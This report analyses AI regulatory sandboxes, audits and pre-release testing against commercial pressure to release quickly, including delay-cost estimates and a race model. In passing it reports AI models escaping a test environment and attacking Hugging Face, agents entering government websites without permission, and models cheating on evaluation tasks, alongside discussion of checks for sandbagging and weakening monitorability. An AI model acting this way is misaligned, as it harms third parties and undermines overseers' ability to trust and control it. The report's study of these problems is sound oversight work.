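# AI regulatory sandboxes, audits and the commercial pressure to release quickly

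## What sandboxes, audits and pre-release tests are

Regulatory sandboxes, audits and pre-release tests are ways to check whether an AI product is safe and lawful, and most involve someone outside the company that built it. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a firm develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision, with agreed guidance or relief from legal requirements. In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's systems, practices or safety claims against a stated standard. A pre-release test measures what a model can do, or tends to do, before the company makes it available to others.

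Sandboxes, audits and pre-release tests take time, and AI companies earn more by releasing early. A developer's cost of delay is the revenue, customers and standing in the field that it gives up by waiting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes safety teams under pressure to narrow the scope of their checks, or to sign off early, to keep a launch on schedule. Designers of assessment regimes have to account for this pressure, because a developer may respond to a slow or costly regime by bypassing it.

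### One model's path to release

Who can examine a model, and who can stop it, depends on how far it has travelled from the team that trained it. Take Mythos 5, which the San Francisco developer Anthropic unveiled in June 2026 together with Fable 5, a version the company pitched as safer. Both were frontier models, that is, among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. (Brundage and colleagues draw the line at one year behind the state of the art; each law sets its own threshold.)

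When training ends, the model exists only inside the company. Staff test it under the company's safety framework, its published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a risk threshold. Outsiders take part by invitation. In the technical report that accompanied the two models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could help with making known chemical and biological weapons but fell short of its threshold for novel ones, though it said the second judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. METR, an outside evaluator, also tested how well the model could automate AI research, and its results agreed with Anthropic's view that the model remained well below the company's own engineers. An evaluator such as METR can report a worrying result at this stage, but the company ordinarily decides whether to hold the model back.

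The next stage is often internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff start using the model for their work, sometimes well before any customer does. Outsiders see less of this stage than of any other. It still carries risk because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can cause harm without being released, and a company may keep its most dangerous systems for internal use only. Illinois will require large frontier developers to send a state emergency agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Developers do not have to wait for a response.

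Selected partners then get access to the model. This already counts as release, which here means making a model available to anyone outside the company. In a staged release, developers start with a small group and widen access as evidence of safety accumulates. Anthropic ran a partner programme for its Mythos models called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar one called Daybreak. Both companies used to choose the members themselves. By July 2026 the US administration was dictating who got access, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before the partners get it. A fixed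 period of this kind is called a review window. General release usually follows the partner phase, so the wait before a model reaches the open market can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

General release opens a model to everyone's scrutiny, and a government can still intervene afterwards. On 12 June, days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. It therefore restricted internal deployment too. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the department let Mythos 5 return two weeks later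 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Fable 5 came back at the end of the month with an additional classifier, a program that screens users' requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the classifier blocks a technique from an Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change. It is less clear that the shutdown was justified. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

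The timing of a test matters as much as its depth. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested earlier Anthropic systems at several stages of development, and its findings led the company to change its defences. It did not get to test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a later review can still find faults, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch. Because the institute tests by invitation, it could lose access without any change in the law. The White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the British testers until it had made sure that US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

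### Testing, auditing, certifying, supervising

People use "assessment" loosely for four activities that differ in what the examiner looks at and in what happens afterwards.

Evaluators test a model with or without its safeguards. They give it tasks, try to break its defences and record the results. The company then decides how to respond, unless its safety framework or a law has already specified the response.

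An auditor examines the company by reading governance records, interviewing staff, checking security and comparing the findings with a standard, and may also rely on tests. If a model proves harmless in every test but its developer keeps the model's files on a badly guarded server, the testers would miss the problem, but a competent auditor should catch it. In a narrower kind of audit, the auditor checks only whether the company follows its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that such reviews would make companies keep their promises more often, but would also add costs, create some risk to confidential information and possibly damage companies' reputations.

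Third-party assessments and audits are easy to confuse in company announcements. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, expressly excludes wider auditing practice and checks of regulatory compliance from its technical report on third-party assessments. A developer that advertises a "third-party assessment" may therefore mean only that an outside group tested one capability of one model.

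Certification applies to a product with a stated purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. The main example is the conformity assessment in the EU's AI Act, which providers will have to complete before selling a "high-risk" system in the EU. For most of the stand-alone uses on the Act's list, the provider checks its own system against the legal requirements and signs a declaration. An outside body assesses some biometric systems, as well as products that already need independent approval, such as many medical devices. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the EU regime as one that relies on the manufacturer's own word. It also notes that general-purpose AI does not fit a system designed for products with a stated purpose. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI. Certification is not yet mandatory under the Act. Because the technical standards are unfinished, the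 EU has moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the law firm Cobalt explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority supervises a firm's trial of an AI system. The firm and the authority agree on a plan, the firm develops or tests its system while officials advise on legal questions, and an exit report records what they learned. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the aim is to get compliant products to market faster. The firm does not receive a certificate when it leaves the sandbox and still has to go through the conformity assessment, where it can use the exit report as evidence.

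### Small firms and frontier developers

Sandboxes and audits mostly reach different companies. The EU's sandboxes are voluntary and include special measures for small firms and start-ups, as Marcelin explains in *AI regulatory sandboxes* for the European Parliament's research service. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and a German simulation covered two medical products. The EU may now set up its own sandbox, which will give smaller companies priority, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Frontier developers deal instead with testers and, increasingly, auditors. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have written for these developers. All three laws centre on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit.

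The conflict between checking and speed takes two forms. A start-up with a diagnostic tool often loses time because it does not know what the law requires. Supervision may bring its launch forward if the regulator answers quickly, but paperwork and waiting lists could use up the time saved. A frontier developer already has lawyers and a finished model, so testing delays its launch while competitors can sell. The testing may later earn it trust or contracts, but will seldom get it to market sooner.

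Many small firms build on a frontier model, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on.

### What would count as reconciling the two aims

A regime reconciles assessment with commercial speed, in the sense used from here on, if it meets three tests:

1. The assessment can change a release decision.
2. A developer that complies does not lose so much that it evades the regime or leaves.
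3. A rival that skips assessment gains little by doing so.

A changed decision can mean a postponement, a smaller group of first users or an added safeguard, as well as a cancelled launch. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers at the administration's request, O'Brien reports, even though the company maintained that the model did not cross its own risk threshold. In other cases it is less clear whether the results affected the decision. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low", and released the model. That may well have been right, but outsiders can judge whether an estimate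 affects a launch only if the developer has said beforehand which estimate would hold a model back. If no result could have changed anything, the company will probably meet the letter of its duty and carry on as before.

How often audits happen also matters. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 by September, so an annual audit will come too late for some launches. It can still change how the company decides on later launches, though this effect is weaker.

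Compliance will always burden a developer to some degree, and the second test concerns how the developer responds. A firm might pick the most lenient sandbox in the EU, a risk that Marcelin raises. It might also launch first in another country or keep its strongest model for internal use. To counter this, designers can make the assessment quicker or offer something in return, such as a safe harbour, which gives legal protection to a developer that meets a stated standard or passes an audit. Developers can be under pressure to accept even a voluntary review. The US government is a large customer of these companies, as Fenwick points out, and a developer that declines may lose out elsewhere. OpenAI accepted the June restriction but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

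Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies submit to audits, the responsible ones bear the cost and the public remains exposed to the worst companies. A careless developer can make the same safety claims for less money. They expect audited companies to win business from governments and regulated industries, which would shift the advantage to those companies, but this was mostly a forecast when they wrote in January 2026.

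A regime has to meet all three conditions at once, because it can easily meet any one of them by giving up another. A regime with no requirements drives nobody away and gives evaders no advantage, but it doesn't change release decisions. A government that can switch off any model overnight does change them, but a developer cannot plan around that power and has good reason to look for a way out of its reach.

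### The main regimes in December 2026

Few of the regimes below both bind developers and operate before release. California's law has applied since January 2026. The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027 and its audit duty in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU has extended the deadline for member states to set up their sandboxes to 2 August 2027, the law firm CMS reports. US officials finished the voluntary federal framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

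| Regime | Binding or voluntary | Before or after release | Who examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal review window | Voluntary | Before, for up to 30 days | Federal agencies |
| US export controls | Binding | Either; after release in June 2026 | Commerce Department |
| UK AI Security Institute testing | Voluntary | Mostly before | Government researchers |
| California and New York frontier laws | Binding in California since January 2026, in New York from January 2027 | Both: reports at release, incident reports later | The developer, which reports to the public and the state |
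| Illinois frontier law | Binding from January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Both: report before release, audit every year | The developer, then an independent auditor |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Binding, with a voluntary code of practice | Both | The developer; the EU's AI Office can run its own tests |
| EU conformity assessment | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Before | The developer or an outside body |
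| EU regulatory sandboxes | Voluntary for firms | Mostly before | National authorities; the AI Office for an EU-level sandbox |

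## Estimating what a delay costs a developer

A developer that can choose whether to submit a model for assessment will compare the cost of waiting with the benefits of taking part. If the assessment is compulsory, the developer will compare the cost of waiting with the cost of evading the assessment. A regulator can use public accounts to estimate fairly well how much revenue a delay defers. The losses from customers switching permanently to a rival, or from weaker standing with investors and staff, are harder to estimate, and either can be much larger.

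A short formula covers the revenue and the customers:

cost of delay = R × (g × D + s × T)

R is the developer's revenue per day, g is the fraction by which the new model would raise that revenue, and D is the length of the wait in days. s is the share of existing revenue lost permanently when customers leave, and T is the number of days those customers would otherwise have stayed. The part in brackets is in days of revenue, so it can be compared across developers of different sizes.

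### Thirty days at Anthropic

Anthropic is a convenient example because it has had to publish its accounts as it prepares to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Over 92 days, that is about $185 million a day.

Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10%, a figure that is assumed and not taken from the accounts. The model would then bring in $18.5 million a day, so a 30-day wait would defer about $550 million, or three days of the developer's current revenue. A 10-day wait would defer about $185 million.

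It is hard to tell whether 10% is realistic. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters, but some of that growth came from customers finding more uses for models they already had. A new flagship also takes some sales from the company's older models. 潘 (Pan, 2026) reports in *从"减速"到"加油"！Astra两周抢占13%份额*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that many business customers preferred the cheaper Opus 5 to Fable 5. New models can also bring lower prices. Nolan reports that price cuts on new versions, together with contractual discounts, took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters, slightly more than the revenue deferred by the 30-day wait in this example.

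A 30-day delay defers sales only if the model's whole sales life moves back by 30 days. If Anthropic still replaces the model on the date it had planned, it loses the month's extra sales. Fable 5 was the newest version for less than three months, so a 30-day wait would have used up about a third of that time.

The developer's loss also depends on which costs it can avoid while it waits. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15% in the third quarter. At that margin, $550 million of revenue yields about $80 million of profit, but the loss from waiting would be larger because a developer must still pay for servers it has committed to, even if they sit idle. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $9.9 billion that quarter, or 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business site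 财经网 (Caijing). If the company could avoid only those costs, in proportion to the sales it put off, the 30-day wait would cost it about $230 million. If it could avoid no costs, it would lose the full $550 million.

The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the quarter, and it could presumably have bought some of that later. It could also use spare servers to run older models or do research.

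### Customers who leave for good

The estimate is much higher if customers switch permanently. If customers who account for 1% of Anthropic's revenue leave, and would otherwise have stayed for a year at their current spending, the company loses about $675 million, which is more than the 30-day wait defers. The table shows how the total, measured in revenue, changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | 10-day wait | 30-day wait |
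|---|---|---|
| New model adds 5%, nobody leaves | $90 million | $280 million |
| New model adds 10%, nobody leaves | $185 million | $550 million |
| New model adds 20%, nobody leaves | $370 million | $1.1 billion |
| New model adds 10%, and 1% of revenue leaves for a year | $860 million | $1.2 billion |
| New model adds 10%, and 5% of revenue leaves for a year | $3.6 billion | $3.9 billion |

In the bottom row, nearly all of the cost depends on whether customers leave, and the length of the wait hardly matters. Customers are more likely to leave when a rival has just launched something better, so a 10-day review that overlaps with a rival's launch may cost more than a 30-day review in a month with no such launch.

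A lost customer may also have been worth more than its current spending suggests. 财经网 puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers spend roughly nine times what they spent a year before. Such growth is unlikely to continue for long, but a developer that loses a customer during a period of rapid growth also loses some of the increase in that customer's spending.

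The best recent evidence of how readily customers switch comes from September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that about two weeks later Astra accounted for around 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, a corporate expense platform, against 8% for Anthropic's Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model of their choice, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. 潘 puts Anthropic's share of use there at about 35% in early September, down from more than 50% in the first half of the year.

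These figures probably overstate how easily Anthropic's customers as a whole would leave. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so it attracts people who like to switch, and they can switch back just as quickly. Some investors told Reuters that Astra was no great threat to Anthropic, because large companies take a long time to replace a supplier. An estimate should therefore use a separate value of s for each group of customers, fairly high for developers who can change models in an afternoon and low for a bank that has signed a contract and trained its staff.

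Another problem with using September as evidence is that Anthropic had not delayed anything. It released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra came out, and customers moved anyway. A regulator can therefore use the episode to estimate what a developer loses by having the weaker model, but a delay causes that loss only if a rival pulls ahead in the meantime.

### Investors and staff

Some investors considering Anthropic's share sale told Reuters that they were reassessing its position as the leading supplier to businesses. Hsiao (2026) observes in *Anthropic reportedly weighs a new model, outside safety auditors* that Anthropic had to persuade investors that its models were still competitive, but to keep its reputation for safety, it also had to show that it would move more slowly than it could.

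One case gives a rough estimate of how strongly investors react. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports that prediction markets lowered their valuation of Anthropic by about 4% after news that its growth had slowed in the third quarter. He attributes the slowdown largely to a period when its models were weaker relative to rivals'. A 4% fall is $4 billion for every $100 billion a company is worth, or about seven times the revenue deferred in the 30-day example.

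Adding a fall in the company's value to the other costs would count some losses twice, because the fall already reflects the sales that investors expect the company to lose. The fall affects the company's finances mainly when the company sells shares or pays staff with them, so the pressure is greatest just before a listing. OpenAI reduced this pressure somewhat in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public in 2026 and said that concerns about AI safety made it a bad time.

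Anthropic could easily afford to wait. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, Nolan reports, and $550 million is less than 0.4% of that. A delay is unattractive because the company could fall behind, and subsidizing the cost of testing would do little to reduce that risk.

Staff reactions could raise or lower the cost of a delay. Employees with shares gain from a quick release that lifts the company's value, but some employees object when managers rush. Nobody has a good way to price this, so it is better to leave it out of the formula and treat it as a reason for caution about the result.

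### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically why a developer might cut safety even though a disaster would harm it too. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). (This s is unrelated to the share of customers above.) The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

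A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. If μ is 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

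Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has now made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. Teams go on cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, at

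s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, teams choose complete safety. This is also why adding teams makes the race more dangerous. A team in a crowded field would seldom win by being careful, so it gives up little by taking a risk.

Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level of s − Δ, where s is the leader's. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking is worth the risk only if s is higher than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes fewer precautions than one with a large lead.

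The table applies the formulas to μ = 2 and e = 1. The figures are the chance of a disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous here because teams can use it to decide when to gamble. A team takes more risk when it knows it is weak, and a leader takes more risk when it knows a rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When capability matters little and enmity is low, though, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because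 a weak team is then less likely to win.

### How well the model fits the market

The model describes a single race with one winner. AI companies compete again every few months, and investors told Reuters that they expect the lead to keep changing hands. Losing one round matters less than losing the whole race would, which weakens the incentive to cut safety, but repeated rounds also give a company more chances to do so. Enmity in the model corresponds roughly to the business that a company permanently loses when a rival releases first. The September figures suggest that this loss is substantial for small developers and lower for large firms.

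The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that systems need at least some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world. This seems right for some risks. A business does not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so fixing that fault also improves the product. The objection is less convincing for biological weapons, where safeguards protect third parties and mostly irritate legitimate customers. Commercial pressure is likely to reduce testing for risks of that kind the most.

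In the model, a team that causes a disaster suffers the worst possible outcome. Actual developers bear only part of the harm they cause, so in this respect the model overstates their incentive to avoid disasters.

It is harder to say which information case applies. Companies can measure a rival's model once it is on sale, but they know much less about what the rival has in training. A regime that published detailed capability results before release would move the market towards full information, which often raises the risk in the theoretical model. That is a reason to keep such results confidential until launch, although the theoretical model is too simple to settle the matter. It does not justify secrecy about precautions. The teams in the model work out how careful their rivals will be, without an auditor to confirm it. An audit that gave a developer good reason to believe that its rivals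 had not cut corners might well reduce the pressure on it to do so.

### Reports that developers shortened tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for evaluating new models from months to days. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the report drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it. They said that testers had six months to examine GPT-4, an earlier model, but that some had less than a week for o3, the company's next model. They blamed competition, including from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and complained that they sometimes tested a less advanced version than the one OpenAI released.

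Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also pointed to its automated tools and to tests on "near final" models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

Automation is only a partial answer. A program can run in a day tests that once took people weeks, but testers found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. At that pace, a 30-day review would have ended before they found them.

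By July 2026 the complaint had spread beyond one company. Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers said developers were giving them far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model, and they reached its usage cap before they could finish a large test. Extra days would help such a group only if the developer also raised the cap.

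The testers could not easily object, because developers gave them access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, told Axios. He thought this dependence led to the short testing windows and limited access. The article includes no developer's response about testing times and does not specify how many testers had lost time or at which companies.

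The most direct evidence appeared in September 2026, when The New York Times reported on emails it had seen between OpenAI employees and executives. Two employees had warned that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to Business Standard's version of the report, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the start-up Hugging Face. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems reported to it, according to a summary The Straits Times printed with the same report.

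The three reports rely largely on unnamed people, some of whom have an interest in longer tests, and two of the reports are about the same company. None shows that a longer test would have stopped a particular release. The September report is still strong evidence that release dates affected how OpenAI ran its tests, because the executives gave the date as their reason.

### What developers promise if a rival is less careful

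Safety frameworks can explicitly make allowances for competition. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

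This resembles the process that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others. The last condition limits the damage, because if every developer had such a clause and kept to it, no one could use it to drop below a competitor, and the reductions would soon stop. But a single careless developer with no framework could still lead the others to lower their safety to just above its own level. OpenAI would also judge the overall risk itself, at a time when it would have a commercial reason to find the risk acceptable. An outside check on that judgment would make the clause much more credible.

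Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but will slow its development of more capable models only if the whole industry does. This is less worrying than a similar condition on safeguards, since a company can develop models quickly and still protect them well. But it suggests that a regulator should not expect one developer to accept a long delay alone.

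### Why developers sometimes wait

Developers sometimes hold models back. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks. Saachi Jain, by then the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", which *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) describes as staying "within scope and authorization". A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI announced the Astra delay itself, unlike the June restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

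This case is good evidence that a test can change a release decision even when waiting costs money, but weaker evidence that developers will generally respond this way. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The company also had GPT-6 Astra on the market and gaining customers. In the race model, a leader with a comfortable margin can take more safety precautions, and that describes OpenAI's position at the time fairly well.

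On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve AI more slowly. Within a week, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra. Competitive pressure had clearly reached the company despite his call for a slowdown. But one of Reuters' sources said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision, so the report does not show that the company cut any test short.

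Some buyers will pay for assurance, or at least avoid a supplier that worries them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand more protection in their contracts, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But the warning concerns a political dispute, and companies list every risk they can think of in such documents. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, yet sales figures show business customers moving towards OpenAI less than two months later, in September. OpenAI might have sold even more without the breach, but there is little sign here that buyers punished it.

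OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot it began in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four research groups will examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If assessors can start while a model is still in training, less of their work has to be done between the end of training and the launch.

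A much larger failure could still cost the developer more than it gained by releasing quickly. According to the same prospectus, losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Suppose also that a serious public failure would cost Anthropic one quarter's revenue, or $17 billion. A 30-day test that defers $550 million then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a failure by about 3.3 percentage points. If we count only the $80 million of profit, the threshold is about half a point. If the test also drives away customers worth 5% of revenue for a year, the cost in revenue rises to $3.9 billion and the threshold to 23 points, a reduction that hardly any test could achieve.

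The developer's calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company. If the failure did them ten times as much damage as it did Anthropic, a 30-day test that defers $550 million would be worthwhile for society if it reduced the risk by at least 0.3 points. For reductions between 0.3 and 3.3 points, the developer would prefer to skip a test that the public would want.

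## Fitting safety tests into a release schedule

A safety test costs a developer the most when it delays the sale of a finished model. Testers can shorten that delay without weakening the test by doing part of the work while the model is still in training, though they cannot move every step earlier.

### The steps of an outside test

METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model from November 2025, began with a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. METR gave the model 170 tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve to find the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeded half the time. This length, which METR calls the time horizon, was about 2 hours 40 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

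A test like this needs a large usage allowance. METR let the model use up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each attempt, so one pass through all the tasks could take up to 5.4 billion tokens, though the short tasks need far fewer. Using more than 5 million tokens per attempt improved the model's results only modestly, but METR needed the larger budget to establish that.

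Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. METR tried running the model with different software, including OpenAI's own Codex, in case METR's usual setup was limiting its performance. The model seemed to do worse with the alternatives, but METR did not manage an exact comparison during the assessment.

After testing, METR staff analyzed the failed attempts and identified seven problematic tasks. Leaving those out raised the model's time horizon to almost three and a half hours. Counting the model's cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither change affected METR's conclusion that the risk was low.

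When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. It was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI had supplied from other tests to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

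The last steps are the report and the developer's response. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, six days after receiving METR's preliminary results on the model. That is enough time to add a filter or postpone a launch, but probably too little to retrain a model and test it again.

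### How long testers get, and what it costs

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get much less. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results.

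| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days |
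| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | Eight days |

Many developers don't disclose how long their tests lasted, so the table can't show a trend across the industry, but none of these tests clearly reached 20 business days. Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, so even a 30-day window would leave only two days for the report and any repairs.

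The tests cost little compared with the delay. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers supply access and tokens. Harder tests cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a realistic hacking test would require him to buy zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost at most $2 million, less than three hours of the revenue deferred in the Anthropic example above. One AI company dismissed his concern and told him its model could search for new flaws on the open internet.

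### What can happen before the final model exists

Months before a release, evaluators can agree on contracts, set up secure access and measure how long people take on each task. They can also debug their tests on earlier checkpoints and look for bad behavior that training is rewarding.

Software can run the tasks, score most of them and do a first search for cheating. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) credits AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with catching many cases of cheating and helping to show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. People still have to check the doubtful cases. AI review also depends on reasoning that the reviewer can follow, and *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models.

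Evaluators cannot test the safeguards that customers will get until the developer has finished them, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a great deal in the last 20 business days before release. A sensible compromise is for evaluators to do most of the work on a near-final checkpoint and repeat a fixed set of tests on the final model. If the results differ by more than an agreed margin, the evaluators get more time.

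Deeper access to a model can partly make up for a short testing period. Evaluators who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token need fewer runs to get a precise estimate. But Charnock and colleagues do not think one kind of access can replace another. Backdoors, for instance, are very hard to find without looking inside the model, and evaluators need time to use deeper access.

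### A 30-day and a 10-day timetable

The timetables below are illustrations based on METR's steps. They assume that contracts and test software are ready before day 1. The longer one would only just fit into the federal review window.

| Step | 30 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Connect, confirm the model version, make trial runs | Days 1–2 | Day 1 |
| Run existing tests | Days 3–8 | Days 2–4 |
| Try other prompts, tools and budgets; build new tests where results are surprising | Days 9–16 | A few expert attempts during days 2–4 |
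| Read transcripts, correct for cheating, rerun faulty tasks | Days 17–20 | Days 5–6, on a sample |
| Give the developer preliminary findings | Day 21 | Day 7 |
| Developer makes repairs; evaluators retest the final version | Days 22–27 | Days 8–9 |
| Report and release decision | Days 28–30 | Day 10, with the full report to follow |

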